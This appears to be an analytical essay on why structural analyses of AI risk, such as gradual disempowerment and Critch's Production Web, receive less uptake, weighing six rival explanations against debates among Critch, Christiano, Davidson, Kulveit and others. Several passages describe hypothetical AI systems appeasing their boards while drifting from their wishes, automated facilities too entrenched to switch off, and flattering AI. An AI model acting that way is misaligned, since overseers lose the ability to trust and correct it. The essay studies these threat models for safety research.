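# Why structural analyses of AI risk are taken up less: testing the rival explanations

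## Structural risk and six explanations for its weak uptake

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not prevent. Suppose AI companies cut short their safety tests because their competitors do. If one company is persuaded to be careful, it may just lose customers while the others continue to cut their tests short.

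Most writing about the dangers of AI focuses on systems that malfunction or people who misuse them, rather than on structural risk. Researchers who work on structural risk have long complained that developers, funders and policymakers overlook their work, and they say this is often because nobody in particular is in a position to act on it. They may be right, but a structural analysis (a paper, report or post that explains how AI could cause structural harm) might also be overlooked because its mechanism is vague, little evidence supports it, nobody can test it, its authors work in departments that these readers tend to ignore, or the harm it describes is less likely than harm from malfunction or misuse.

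### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term goes back to the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts had come to sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In misuse, the system works but a person uses it unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. Both labels focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, so policy targets that step too, by making engineers more careful, punishing the culprit or restricting the obviously dangerous tool.

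Their counterexample is the railways of Europe before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of 1914, this constraint helped turn largely defensive decisions, made under uncertainty, into a very wide war. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but they need the case only to show that a technology can do damage in this way.

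The example rests on a counterfactual test of how much the chance of harm would fall if the agent nearest to the harm acted differently. It would fall a good deal for an accident or a case of misuse, but stay about the same for a structural risk, because someone else under the same pressures would do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

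AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data processing let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate early in a crisis. The war that followed need not involve any AI. Existing pressures can also shape AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' vehicles. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) keeps these two directions of influence and adds feedback loops between them as a third category, arguing that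 the loops are often the main danger.

Most of the argument about AI specifically comes from four later works. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes futures in which competition between automated companies squeezes people out, regardless of which company takes which step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives its name to the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock makes them collapse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways groups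 of AI agents can fight, collude or fail to coordinate, including cases where each agent does what its own user wants.

### A class of risks, or a way of looking at them

Some readers took Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural "perspective" literally, as a way of looking at risks rather than a type of risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out that one can examine any risk for incentives that lead competent, well-meaning people to do harm. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, and a flood of machine-written misinformation would be misuse with structural causes if academic incentives to publish helped to spread the models. They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" deserves. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, and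 how much changing them would reduce it compared with other interventions.

Clarke later became even more sceptical, writing in a comment under the post that the category mostly adds confusing abstraction. Clarke argued that things go wrong through some mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that calling a case structural when it is "mostly" incentives only raises the question of what "mostly" means.

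Other writers broaden the category to cover most AI risk. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and finds race dynamics and corner-cutting even in Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known stories of doom. Kilian treats structural risk as a distinct category but also says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

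If nearly every risk is structural, the complaint about neglect cannot apply to structural risks as a class. A laboratory working on misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend) is already working on a risk with structural causes, but a search for the word "structural" in its publications would miss that work.

The complaint still holds if it is about analyses rather than risks. A single-actor analysis traces harm to one AI system, developer or user, and so points to someone who could prevent it. People can often write both a single-actor and a structural analysis of the same event. In one of Critch's stories, two countries are each set to annihilate the other if they detect an attack, and a detection system malfunctions. An engineer can treat this as an accident and try to lower the error rate, while a diplomat can treat it as a product of mutual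 distrust and look for ways to de-escalate. Critch regards the two approaches as complementary, which seems right, but researchers can still find out which of them readers and institutions take up.

The counterfactual test does set a boundary for "structural risk", but the boundary depends on how the harm is described. If Uber's engineers had left the brake on, that pedestrian would probably have lived, so that particular death doesn't count as structural. If the harm is instead "some company under commercial pressure puts an unsafe car on the road", correcting one team of engineers changes little. Some definitions use a different test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes structural risks as harms from multi-agent dynamics in which no single agent is at fault. The two tests can give different results, since a government might be able to stop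 a race that it did nothing to start.

### What counts as uptake

Uptake is what readers and institutions do with an analysis. They can discuss it, cite it, build on it in further research, fund such research, write it into a company's safety framework (a document committing the company to tests and safeguards), or pass a law. A comment takes ten minutes, while a law may take years and a parliamentary majority, so almost any analysis will get more of the easier kinds of uptake than the harder ones. If many people discussed gradual disempowerment but no law mentioned it, that would show something specific to structural analyses only if single-actor analyses of similar age had got further.

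An analysis can also be taken up in one way but not in another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's short article entered the reading list of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course through which many newcomers reach the field. Google DeepMind made structural risks one of its four risk areas but aimed its strategy at two of the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" as one of five broad areas of impact. Hammond and colleagues' subject has reached government publications. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers failures in the interaction between agents and controls for those failures. Hostile attention is also uptake of a sort. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) spends a whole paper examining the scenarios of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh and concludes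 that they are unlikely to unfold as described.

So the neglect needs to be demonstrated. Much of the case for it rests on researchers' own statements. Kasirzadeh writes that the usual discussion often neglects the accumulative path, Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied", Critch sees too little technical attention, and Kilian finds the research limited. They may all be correct, but people who propose a new approach nearly always report a gap for it to fill, and would probably do so whether the gap were large or small.

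Counting papers is better, and people have begun to do it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorts papers by how they engage across the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, and some structural analyses are much more common in its sample than others. Its rarest theme, found in only six papers, is that systems that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. The idea that racing turns safety into a collective-action problem is just as structural, but it appears in roughly 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in each mode of engagement.

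Weak uptake describes what people did, while calling it neglect implies that they should have done more. That judgment depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. If structural harms are improbable, a small research budget for them might be about right.

### Who owns a problem

The favoured explanation is that structural risks have no owner. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the point in terms of action, writing that many significant risks from AI are beyond the reach of any one company or country acting alone. The language of ownership comes from older work in sociology. *The Culture of Public Problems* (Gusfield, 1981) studies how drink-driving became a public problem in the United States, and distinguishes owning a problem from causal and political responsibility for it. Owning a problem, for Gusfield, means having the power to define it in public. Causal responsibility concerns what brought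 the problem about, and political responsibility concerns who has to do something about it.

In Gusfield's case, the problem came to be defined as a personal one. *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (Moore, 2017) summarises his argument that researchers and officials built the problem as a "drama of individualism" around the figure of the "killer drunk". Car design, road layout and the lack of a late bus home also contribute to drink-driving deaths, but they are hard to portray as villains. In a single-actor analysis of AI, the equivalent villain is the rogue system or the terrorist using a chatbot.

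In arguments about AI the word "owner" slides between three meanings, and the explanation changes with each.

If an owner is whoever people judge responsible, structural risks have owners. Respondents in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 272 experts, named the developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors as most responsible. The word "structural" may still weaken that judgement in particular cases. Commenting on Krueger's post, the safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the word sounds as though no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents.

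An owner may instead mean an actor that could substantially reduce the risk on its own. According to the same expert study, safeguards built into a model cannot resolve structural dynamics, and competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Experts can therefore name who is to blame for a risk even when no actor could substantially reduce it alone.

The owner may instead be whoever has been formally given the task by a law, a mandate or a job description. That actor may lack the power to carry it out. For example, a ministry can be responsible for managing competition between AI companies but have no authority over the foreign ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends closing such gaps by dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications.

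The explanation is strongest when "owner" means an actor able to act alone, because the structural analyses themselves imply that no such actor exists. This definition also makes the explanation harder to test, because there is rarely a structural risk with such an owner to compare with one without. Formally assigned ownership is easier to study, since legislatures can create it on a known date.

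### The six explanations

The rival explanations also have supporters, including some of the people making the complaint. Jedlička finds the gradual scenarios less plausible because they are underspecified as sociology. Hammond and colleagues note that systems of many advanced agents are still rare, so there is little to observe. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the social systems they discuss have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. Critch worries that, among researchers concerned with existential risk, attention to these processes comes mostly from the humanities and social sciences. Critch also sees little overlap between the researchers who think technically about existential risk and those who think technically about such processes, for instance in machine learning with many interacting agents.

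| Explanation | Why readers would hold back | Main observation it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | No actor can do much about the risk alone | Of two analyses equal in clarity, evidence and likelihood, the one that points to an actor able to act alone gets more uptake |
| Vaguer mechanisms | Steps between cause and harm are missing or loose | Structural analyses that spell out each step do as well as single-actor ones |
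| Thinner evidence | Few incidents, data or experiments support the claim | Uptake rises after a telling incident or experiment, though nobody has gained new power to act |
| Poor testability | No result could contradict the claim in time to matter | Researchers take up the parts they can test soon and leave the rest, even within one analysis |
| Authors' disciplines | The authors lack standing or a shared vocabulary with people who build and fund AI | The same argument gets more uptake when machine-learning researchers publish it |
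| Lower probability | Readers think the harm less likely | Readers who rate structural harm as probable as misuse or misalignment, and as severe, support work on it equally |

All six explanations could be true at once, and some would produce others. If nobody is responsible for a risk, nobody funds the experiments, so the evidence stays thin and a sensible reader assigns the harm a lower probability. Social scientists may describe a mechanism in terms that their colleagues find exact but a programmer finds unclear, so a difference between disciplines looks like vagueness.

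All six explanations predict that structural analyses will attract little money, so finding that they do cannot decide between them. An observation helps to decide between two explanations if it has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more probable if one is true than if the other is. For example, a surge of interest after a laboratory experiment, with no change in who could act, would favour thin evidence over missing ownership. It would be only weak evidence against poor testability, since the experiment may also have shown people how to test the claim.

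The six explanations are not exhaustive. Political scientists who study why some problems reach the agenda look at the features of the issue, the people promoting it, and the policy environment of norms, institutions and funding. *Global priority for the care of orphans and other vulnerable children* applies this work to child welfare. Five of the explanations in the table concern the issue, and one, the authors' disciplines, concerns the promoters. None concerns the policy environment. The same literature finds that issues draw more attention when they look relatively simple to address, which is close to the ownership explanation but not identical to it. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If so, even a world government with full authority would not know what to do, and readers might turn away because there is no remedy,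 whoever owned the problem.

People most often confuse vagueness, thin evidence and poor testability with one another, usually by calling structural work "speculative". The railway example shows how the three differ. Its mechanism is precise, down to the timetables, and archives hold plenty of evidence. Historians still disagree, partly because nobody can test what would have happened in 1914 without the trains.

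Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, and they expect AI to push it towards zero. This economic claim is definite and concerns a number that statisticians already publish, so it is neither vague nor untestable in principle. But it lacked evidence when they wrote, because the share had shown no such fall. For the purposes of this section, a claim is testable if an observation could contradict it in time to matter. Whether this one meets that standard depends on whether the share would start to fall while people still had enough influence to respond.

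Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because of how it is worded. Many studies cover the smaller harms it builds on, such as biased decisions or leaks of personal data. But the hypothesis says that these harms become catastrophic once they pass a critical threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves the evaluation of such thresholds to other work. Until someone specifies the threshold, data on the individual harms cannot show whether society is approaching it.

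Jedlička's criticism links vagueness to the last row of the table, but that link is somewhat doubtful, because leaving out detail does not in itself make a forecast less likely. A vague forecast covers more possible futures than any detailed version of it, so it must be at least as probable. Jedlička's stronger point is that both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as people organising against the change. This is an argument that the harm is less likely, and it could succeed even against a scenario that spelled out every step.

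## Are the mechanisms vaguer and the harms less likely?

Structural analyses that people call vague are usually precise about some steps and not others, so it helps to identify which steps are vague. A step is specified if the text states who does what and why, because a critic can then dispute the reason. If the text gives only the result, the step is asserted.

### The Production Web

In Critch's Production Web story, researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing software firms use it to build assistants that recommend business decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that leave decisions to people fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until they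 need nothing from companies outside this web. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies.

Each of these steps has an actor and a motive, but the pace is more doubtful. One admirer of the post argued that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

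The story is most specific about why the law fails. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Nobody can bring a successful case, because antitrust policy requires showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting large amounts of cheap goods.

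After that, the story gives little detail. The companies roughly aim to maximise production, but their actual objective is a set of opaque parameters that developers tuned during the early boom. People eventually realise that these objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the facilities are well defended, and people depend on them too much for basic needs to switch them off. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch gives little reason why companies with human shareholders would do this, beyond the way their software was trained.

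Critch then retells the story with different details, but every version ends the same way. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them.

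In Critch's Production Web story, competitive pressure drives the outcome by rewarding fast production and eliminating slow production, including production by people. Critch can therefore reasonably leave open who automates first. But the outcome does depend on how strong the pressure is and what would be enough to break it, and the story is vague about this while giving details that don't affect the outcome. Critch suggests reducing the pressure to a "tolerable level" but says that working out what this means in any given industry will take more research.

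### Christiano's reply to Critch

In the comments under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned a weak part of the story. He asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its AI systems were loyal to its shareholders. He argued that a loyal company would also automate fully and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds as its owners wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the scenario is dangerous exactly to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

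Critch answered with a mechanism that the original story lacked. An automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without meeting, even though the system may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch named antitrust law as one obstacle. Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. 0.9999 is close to 1, but raised to the millionth power it is practically zero, so small departures from alignment could compound over many decisions.

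This reply supplies the missing people and reasons, but it also makes the danger look less structural. For Christiano, a system that keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment, which alignment researchers are already trying to prevent. Critch agreed that better alignment would help, but thought companies had strong incentives to work on it anyway, so an additional researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries bargain.

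They also disagreed about the size of the pressure. Critch feared that organisations with no plan except to acquire resources would outcompete those that also cared about people. Christiano replied that looking after people would cost a rich economy very little. If one group saved 95 per cent of its income and everyone else saved 99 per cent, Christiano estimated, the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the group keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) of its original share, or about 69 per cent, which slightly strengthens Christiano's point. The loss is then about 31 per cent of the group's original share, and taxes and wars move far more wealth than that.

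Critch answered that a ruthless business culture could spread inside one country too subtly to alarm its leaders, give that country an advantage, and push rivals to copy it. Christiano asked why the ruthless culture would have an advantage, and for a concrete example of how, say, American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate against the interests of both countries. Critch did not give an example, and planned to address the confusion in a new post. The most important step of the argument thus remained unspecified in the thread, although Christiano had asked for it several times.

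Another participant described a version with no obvious gap. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems make hair-trigger threats, sincerely advise their governments that this is the best strategy, and start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano, understood the mechanism and objected only that it was improbable. He argued that leaders would be unlikely to delegate so completely to systems so incompetent, and that an AI this powerful should be able to forecast the risk.

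### The steps of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument, which they also published in 2025 as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work and thought to function. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears, and deliberate steering gets harder too.

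Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, and consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. Firms have reasons to replace workers with AI systems, which they can copy for the cost of the computing power. The systems don't tire, and firms don't owe them a minimum wage or social security contributions. Firms and individuals who expect automation also speed it up, because they stop investing in skills that machines will soon have. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while some tasks still need people and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

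Kulveit and colleagues then distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may live well on dividends or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Both versions require something other than people to control the money. They write that AI systems would command a growing share of resources, and that some may effectively own themselves. They say much less about how the wealth would leave its human owners, and largely assert that it would.

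Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is more original. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, and those that badly damaged their hosts tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit no longer applies once AI systems can produce, spread and select ideas themselves. As an early sign they cite "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and the text entered the training data of later models. An unrelated model, Llama 3.1 405B, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that AI systems can pass a pattern on, though they acknowledge that it did little harm. They do not establish that such patterns would outcompete ones that people prefer.

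The political step has the best historical support. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police would be in a similar position, and could stop a protest before it had any effect. This explains how ordinary citizens could lose power, but not how presidents or generals would. For that, Kulveit and colleagues mostly rely on the idea that officials would depend on AI advice they could not evaluate.

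These systems can correct one another, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm and that corrections can backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it fixes the economic problem but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. This step is well specified, but it is unclear whether it describes the usual outcome, because connections that spread failure could also spread recovery.

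### Davidson's case

Tom Davidson addressed these gaps one at a time in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. These are rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper, but they are the most complete challenge from someone who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously.

On the economy, Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but says some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition may drive these down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can add computing power quickly. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and distribute the money. Capable AI could also invest on its owners' behalf. Davidson thinks this points to a severe concentration of wealth among humans, which is different from everyone losing control.

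The argument about culture follows from this. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money still decide what to pay for. People exploited by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. Davidson grants that citizens could lose their leverage over the state once nobody needs their labour. But the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would keep their formal authority, and truthful AI advisers could tell them where events were heading. Davidson finds it hard to see why these few dozen leaders would compete so fiercely that they all lost control.

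Davidson also thinks much of the work can wait. A sudden AI takeover or a coup may leave no time to respond, whereas in a gradual process people could see what was going wrong and use better AI to fix it. Handing decisions to AI is also not necessarily bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might govern better. A reader who agrees could accept every step that Kulveit and colleagues describe and still deny that the result was harmful.

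Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone is disempowered even though alignment is solved are coherent, but about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is one person's informal estimate of a narrow case. It excludes some harms with structural causes. If a race led companies to release misaligned systems, the result would count as misalignment, and if a market process left a few owners in charge, that would count as concentration of power. The factor of ten is therefore not an estimate of how likely structural harm is in general.

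### The authors' replies

Kulveit replied under the post that the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well, gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment. If it means that AI carries out the considered wishes of humanity, the problem does not arise, by definition. Davidson found this useful but still disagreed, and would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI even under the weaker definition.

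On capital, Kulveit argued that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people living on dividends would depend on the state more than before. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. A co-author standing in for Kulveit made the better argument that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Without wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position. The co-author also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson thought this would simply concentrate wealth among the people who could invest, which seems right, since the same rules would also keep most AI systems from investing.

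Kulveit replied that culture largely forms consumers' preferences, so they do not come to the market with fixed ones. He suggested that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan have influenced what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson responded that people would own the AI systems producing the culture, and that bad ideas had tended to reduce Musk's influence. The example shows that wealth does not protect people from persuasion, but it is little evidence of whether persuasion could take their wealth away.

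On formal power, Kulveit pointed to the British monarch, in whose name officials still collect taxes that the monarch no longer controls. His co-author Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. These cases show that owners and rulers can lose their position to a change they did not foresee or could not join. But the monarchy is a weaker parallel than it looks, because its history seems more like a series of confrontations than a quiet drift. A commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed, James II lost his throne and George III lost the American colonies before later monarchs gave up the rest of their powers peacefully.

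Duvenaud had already answered earlier critics more directly. They argued that loyal AI representatives would protect their owners, and Duvenaud replied that each representative might serve its owner faithfully and still fail to solve a problem that required all of them to cooperate. Duvenaud imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, try to outdo one another with binding threats, or refuse a power-sharing deal because they expected it to weaken their side later. Duvenaud was unsure which they would do, and pointed out that the dispute depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

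In another of Duvenaud's illustrations, monkeys own a valuable forest beside a city and have honest human advocates. The advocates cannot take part in the city's economy as freely as other people, so they become a small and weak constituency. Taxes and rising land prices eventually force even the monkeys with investments to sell, and rent then bankrupts them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people living on a basic income might face similar pressure, because the resources that keep one person alive could run perhaps millions of virtual beings whom others found more sympathetic. These stories do describe how owners might lose their wealth, through rent, taxes and changing moral views, but they don't include estimates of how large these effects would be, and Davidson's doubts are mostly about size.

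Another co-author objected that Davidson was setting the bar too high, because a plausible risk deserves attention even if it is less likely than an AI takeover. Davidson agreed and edited the post. This has some bearing on uptake, because a reader may find an argument plausible enough to study and still put most of their money elsewhere.

### Scenarios without resistance

Jedlička objects that these scenarios contain no feedback to slow them down, and bases this partly on the history of organised resistance to new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expects highly skilled workers to organise more effectively than earlier victims of automation. Societies might split between people whose living depends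 on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside.

Institutional differences should also make the path less uniform. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese state keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička thinks AI is more likely to spread at different speeds and with different results than to produce a single global loss of influence.

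The criticism is fair to the argument overall, but Kulveit and colleagues say more about resistance than it suggests. They ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion. They also argue that automated policing could make revolt impossible. Jedlička treats this last point as marginal to the paper, and the paper does discuss it only briefly, even though automated policing would have to hold back every strike, election and uprising.

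Still, Jedlička shows only that people resist, not that resistance works, and acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Conflict could also make things worse, and Jedlička concludes that the anticipation of advanced AI may cause severe disruption before the technology arrives. These social mechanisms make a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but they could leave the total risk of structural harm the same or higher. Jedlička also gives no more indication than Kulveit and colleagues of how strong any of these mechanisms are.

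### Drawing the causal chain

Since 2025, researchers have tried to answer the charge of vagueness by setting out each link between cause and harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the same template to six risks, including gradual loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and includes a flowchart of one example scenario. Gradual loss of control can therefore be laid out in the same format as a weapon attack. But the flowcharts show only the order of the steps, and Chin did not intend them to quantify the risk.

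Chin's reason for doing this was that writers describe extinction risk from AI in general in fairly vague terms, and that step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity are notably lacking. This criticism applies as much to scenarios about a rogue AI as to structural ones about a runaway economy.

A fair comparison should apply the same test to a familiar single-actor scenario. A biological weapons attack is a good candidate because AI companies already evaluate their models for this risk. In Chin's template, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The actor is a person who wants to kill many people, so the motive is clear. The weakest part of the scenario is how much the model adds to what this person could have done without it. When Chin wrote, there were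 no credible claims that models had suggested previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. The scenario also leaves open whether the attacker could get the materials and do the laboratory work, but these questions are obvious, and researchers can study them separately.

The scenario gets much vaguer if the claimed result is extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster need not kill everyone. Anyone who claims the result would be extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. Few people who worry about biological weapons need to make that argument, because a million deaths would be reason enough to act.

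Gradual disempowerment has no such stopping point. Many readers would regard its well-specified early steps, such as falling wages and a flood of machine-made entertainment, as ordinary economic disruption. It becomes an argument about catastrophe only in its last steps, which are the least specified. So the two scenarios may be similarly vague about the final catastrophe, but that vagueness weakens the structural argument far more.

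Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate sequence leading to permanent disempowerment: AI systems take over important decisions, people's ability to influence events declines, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence for one step does not support the others, so each needs its own argument. For instance, delegating decisions to AI is little evidence of permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the system or revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no probability to the whole sequence.

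The chain makes it easier to see where everyone disagrees. Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence is for the early links. Davidson's owners and leaders, and Jedlička's strikers, might be able to restore people's influence, and Duvenaud's arms race is a reason to think they might fail. But these links are harder to observe than those in the weapons scenario. A pathogen is released on a particular day, whereas nobody could say on which day people lost their last realistic chance to recover their influence.

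### Vague or unlikely

Vagueness and low probability affect a reader's estimate differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 90 per cent chance that AI takes over most important decisions, and a 50 per cent chance that people then lose much of their influence. If the reader can't tell whether the chance of then losing every means of recovery is 2 per cent or 50 per cent, their estimate for the whole chain could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent. This reader's problem is vagueness, and a better account of the last step would help. But a reader who understands the last step and puts it at 2 per cent thinks the harm is unlikely, and more detail may not change their mind.

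Davidson made both complaints, writing that the paper was hard to assess because it was so abstract and that the pressures looked weak in concrete cases. To address this, Davidson also wrote a more detailed version of the argument, in which around 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. People adopt ideologies that justify relying on AI that does not fully serve them, and they come to dislike systems that tell them so. Leaders fail to coordinate because there are hundreds of them, they distrust one another, and none can verify that a rival's AI will keep its promises.

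Davidson found this more convincing than expected, and called it a coherent threat that involves misalignment but no power-seeking. Davidson also found more merit than expected in a version where alignment is solved but companies do not offer truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. Davidson still did not consider it a large threat, because employees and leaders would have strong reasons to want truthful systems for themselves. Vagueness therefore explained only part of Davidson's doubt, and the rest came from a judgement about probability.

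Extra detail will not always help a structural analysis in this way. Jedlička's added mechanisms make the original scenarios less plausible. When Critch filled in the missing step, Christiano classified the result as misalignment, a problem that AI developers already work on. Such reclassification makes it hard to tell whether structural analyses are taken up less because they are vague or because nobody owns the problem. A precise account of how competition leads to disaster has to say who or what makes the harmful decision at each point. Readers can then assign the problem to that person or machine, so the problems still called structural will tend to be those that nobody has yet described precisely.

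The people who know these arguments best do not agree that structural harm is the less likely kind. In a reply to Shulman under the post, Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race in which several cultures give up control of their technology at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at about 3 per cent at most. Davidson seems to rank them the other way, but some of this apparent disagreement about probability is about how to classify the same disaster. Critch counted a race to release unsafe systems as structural, while Davidson counted a catastrophe from such systems as misalignment.

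## Reasons given by developers, readers and authors

Some people who set structural analyses aside have explained why. Google DeepMind's explanation is especially useful because its researchers set aside two kinds of risk in the same document and gave different reasons for each.

### Google DeepMind's two exclusions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is a plan for preventing significant harm to humanity from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. It covers misuse and misalignment but leaves out mistakes and structural risks.

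In this scheme, a mistake is harm that the AI system did not know it would cause. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line that needed maintenance and cause a blackout. The researchers leave mistakes out because they think severe harm from them is significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They leave structural risks out because each one often needs its own approach, and tackling them often takes new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can do little to create.

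The researchers had just given low probability as a reason. If they had also thought structural harm improbable, it would have been easiest to give that reason again. Instead they wrote about what a developer is able to do. This favours the owner explanation for Google DeepMind, where "owner" means a party able to act alone. The researchers also write that restraint by other developers may not accomplish much if one incautious developer races ahead.

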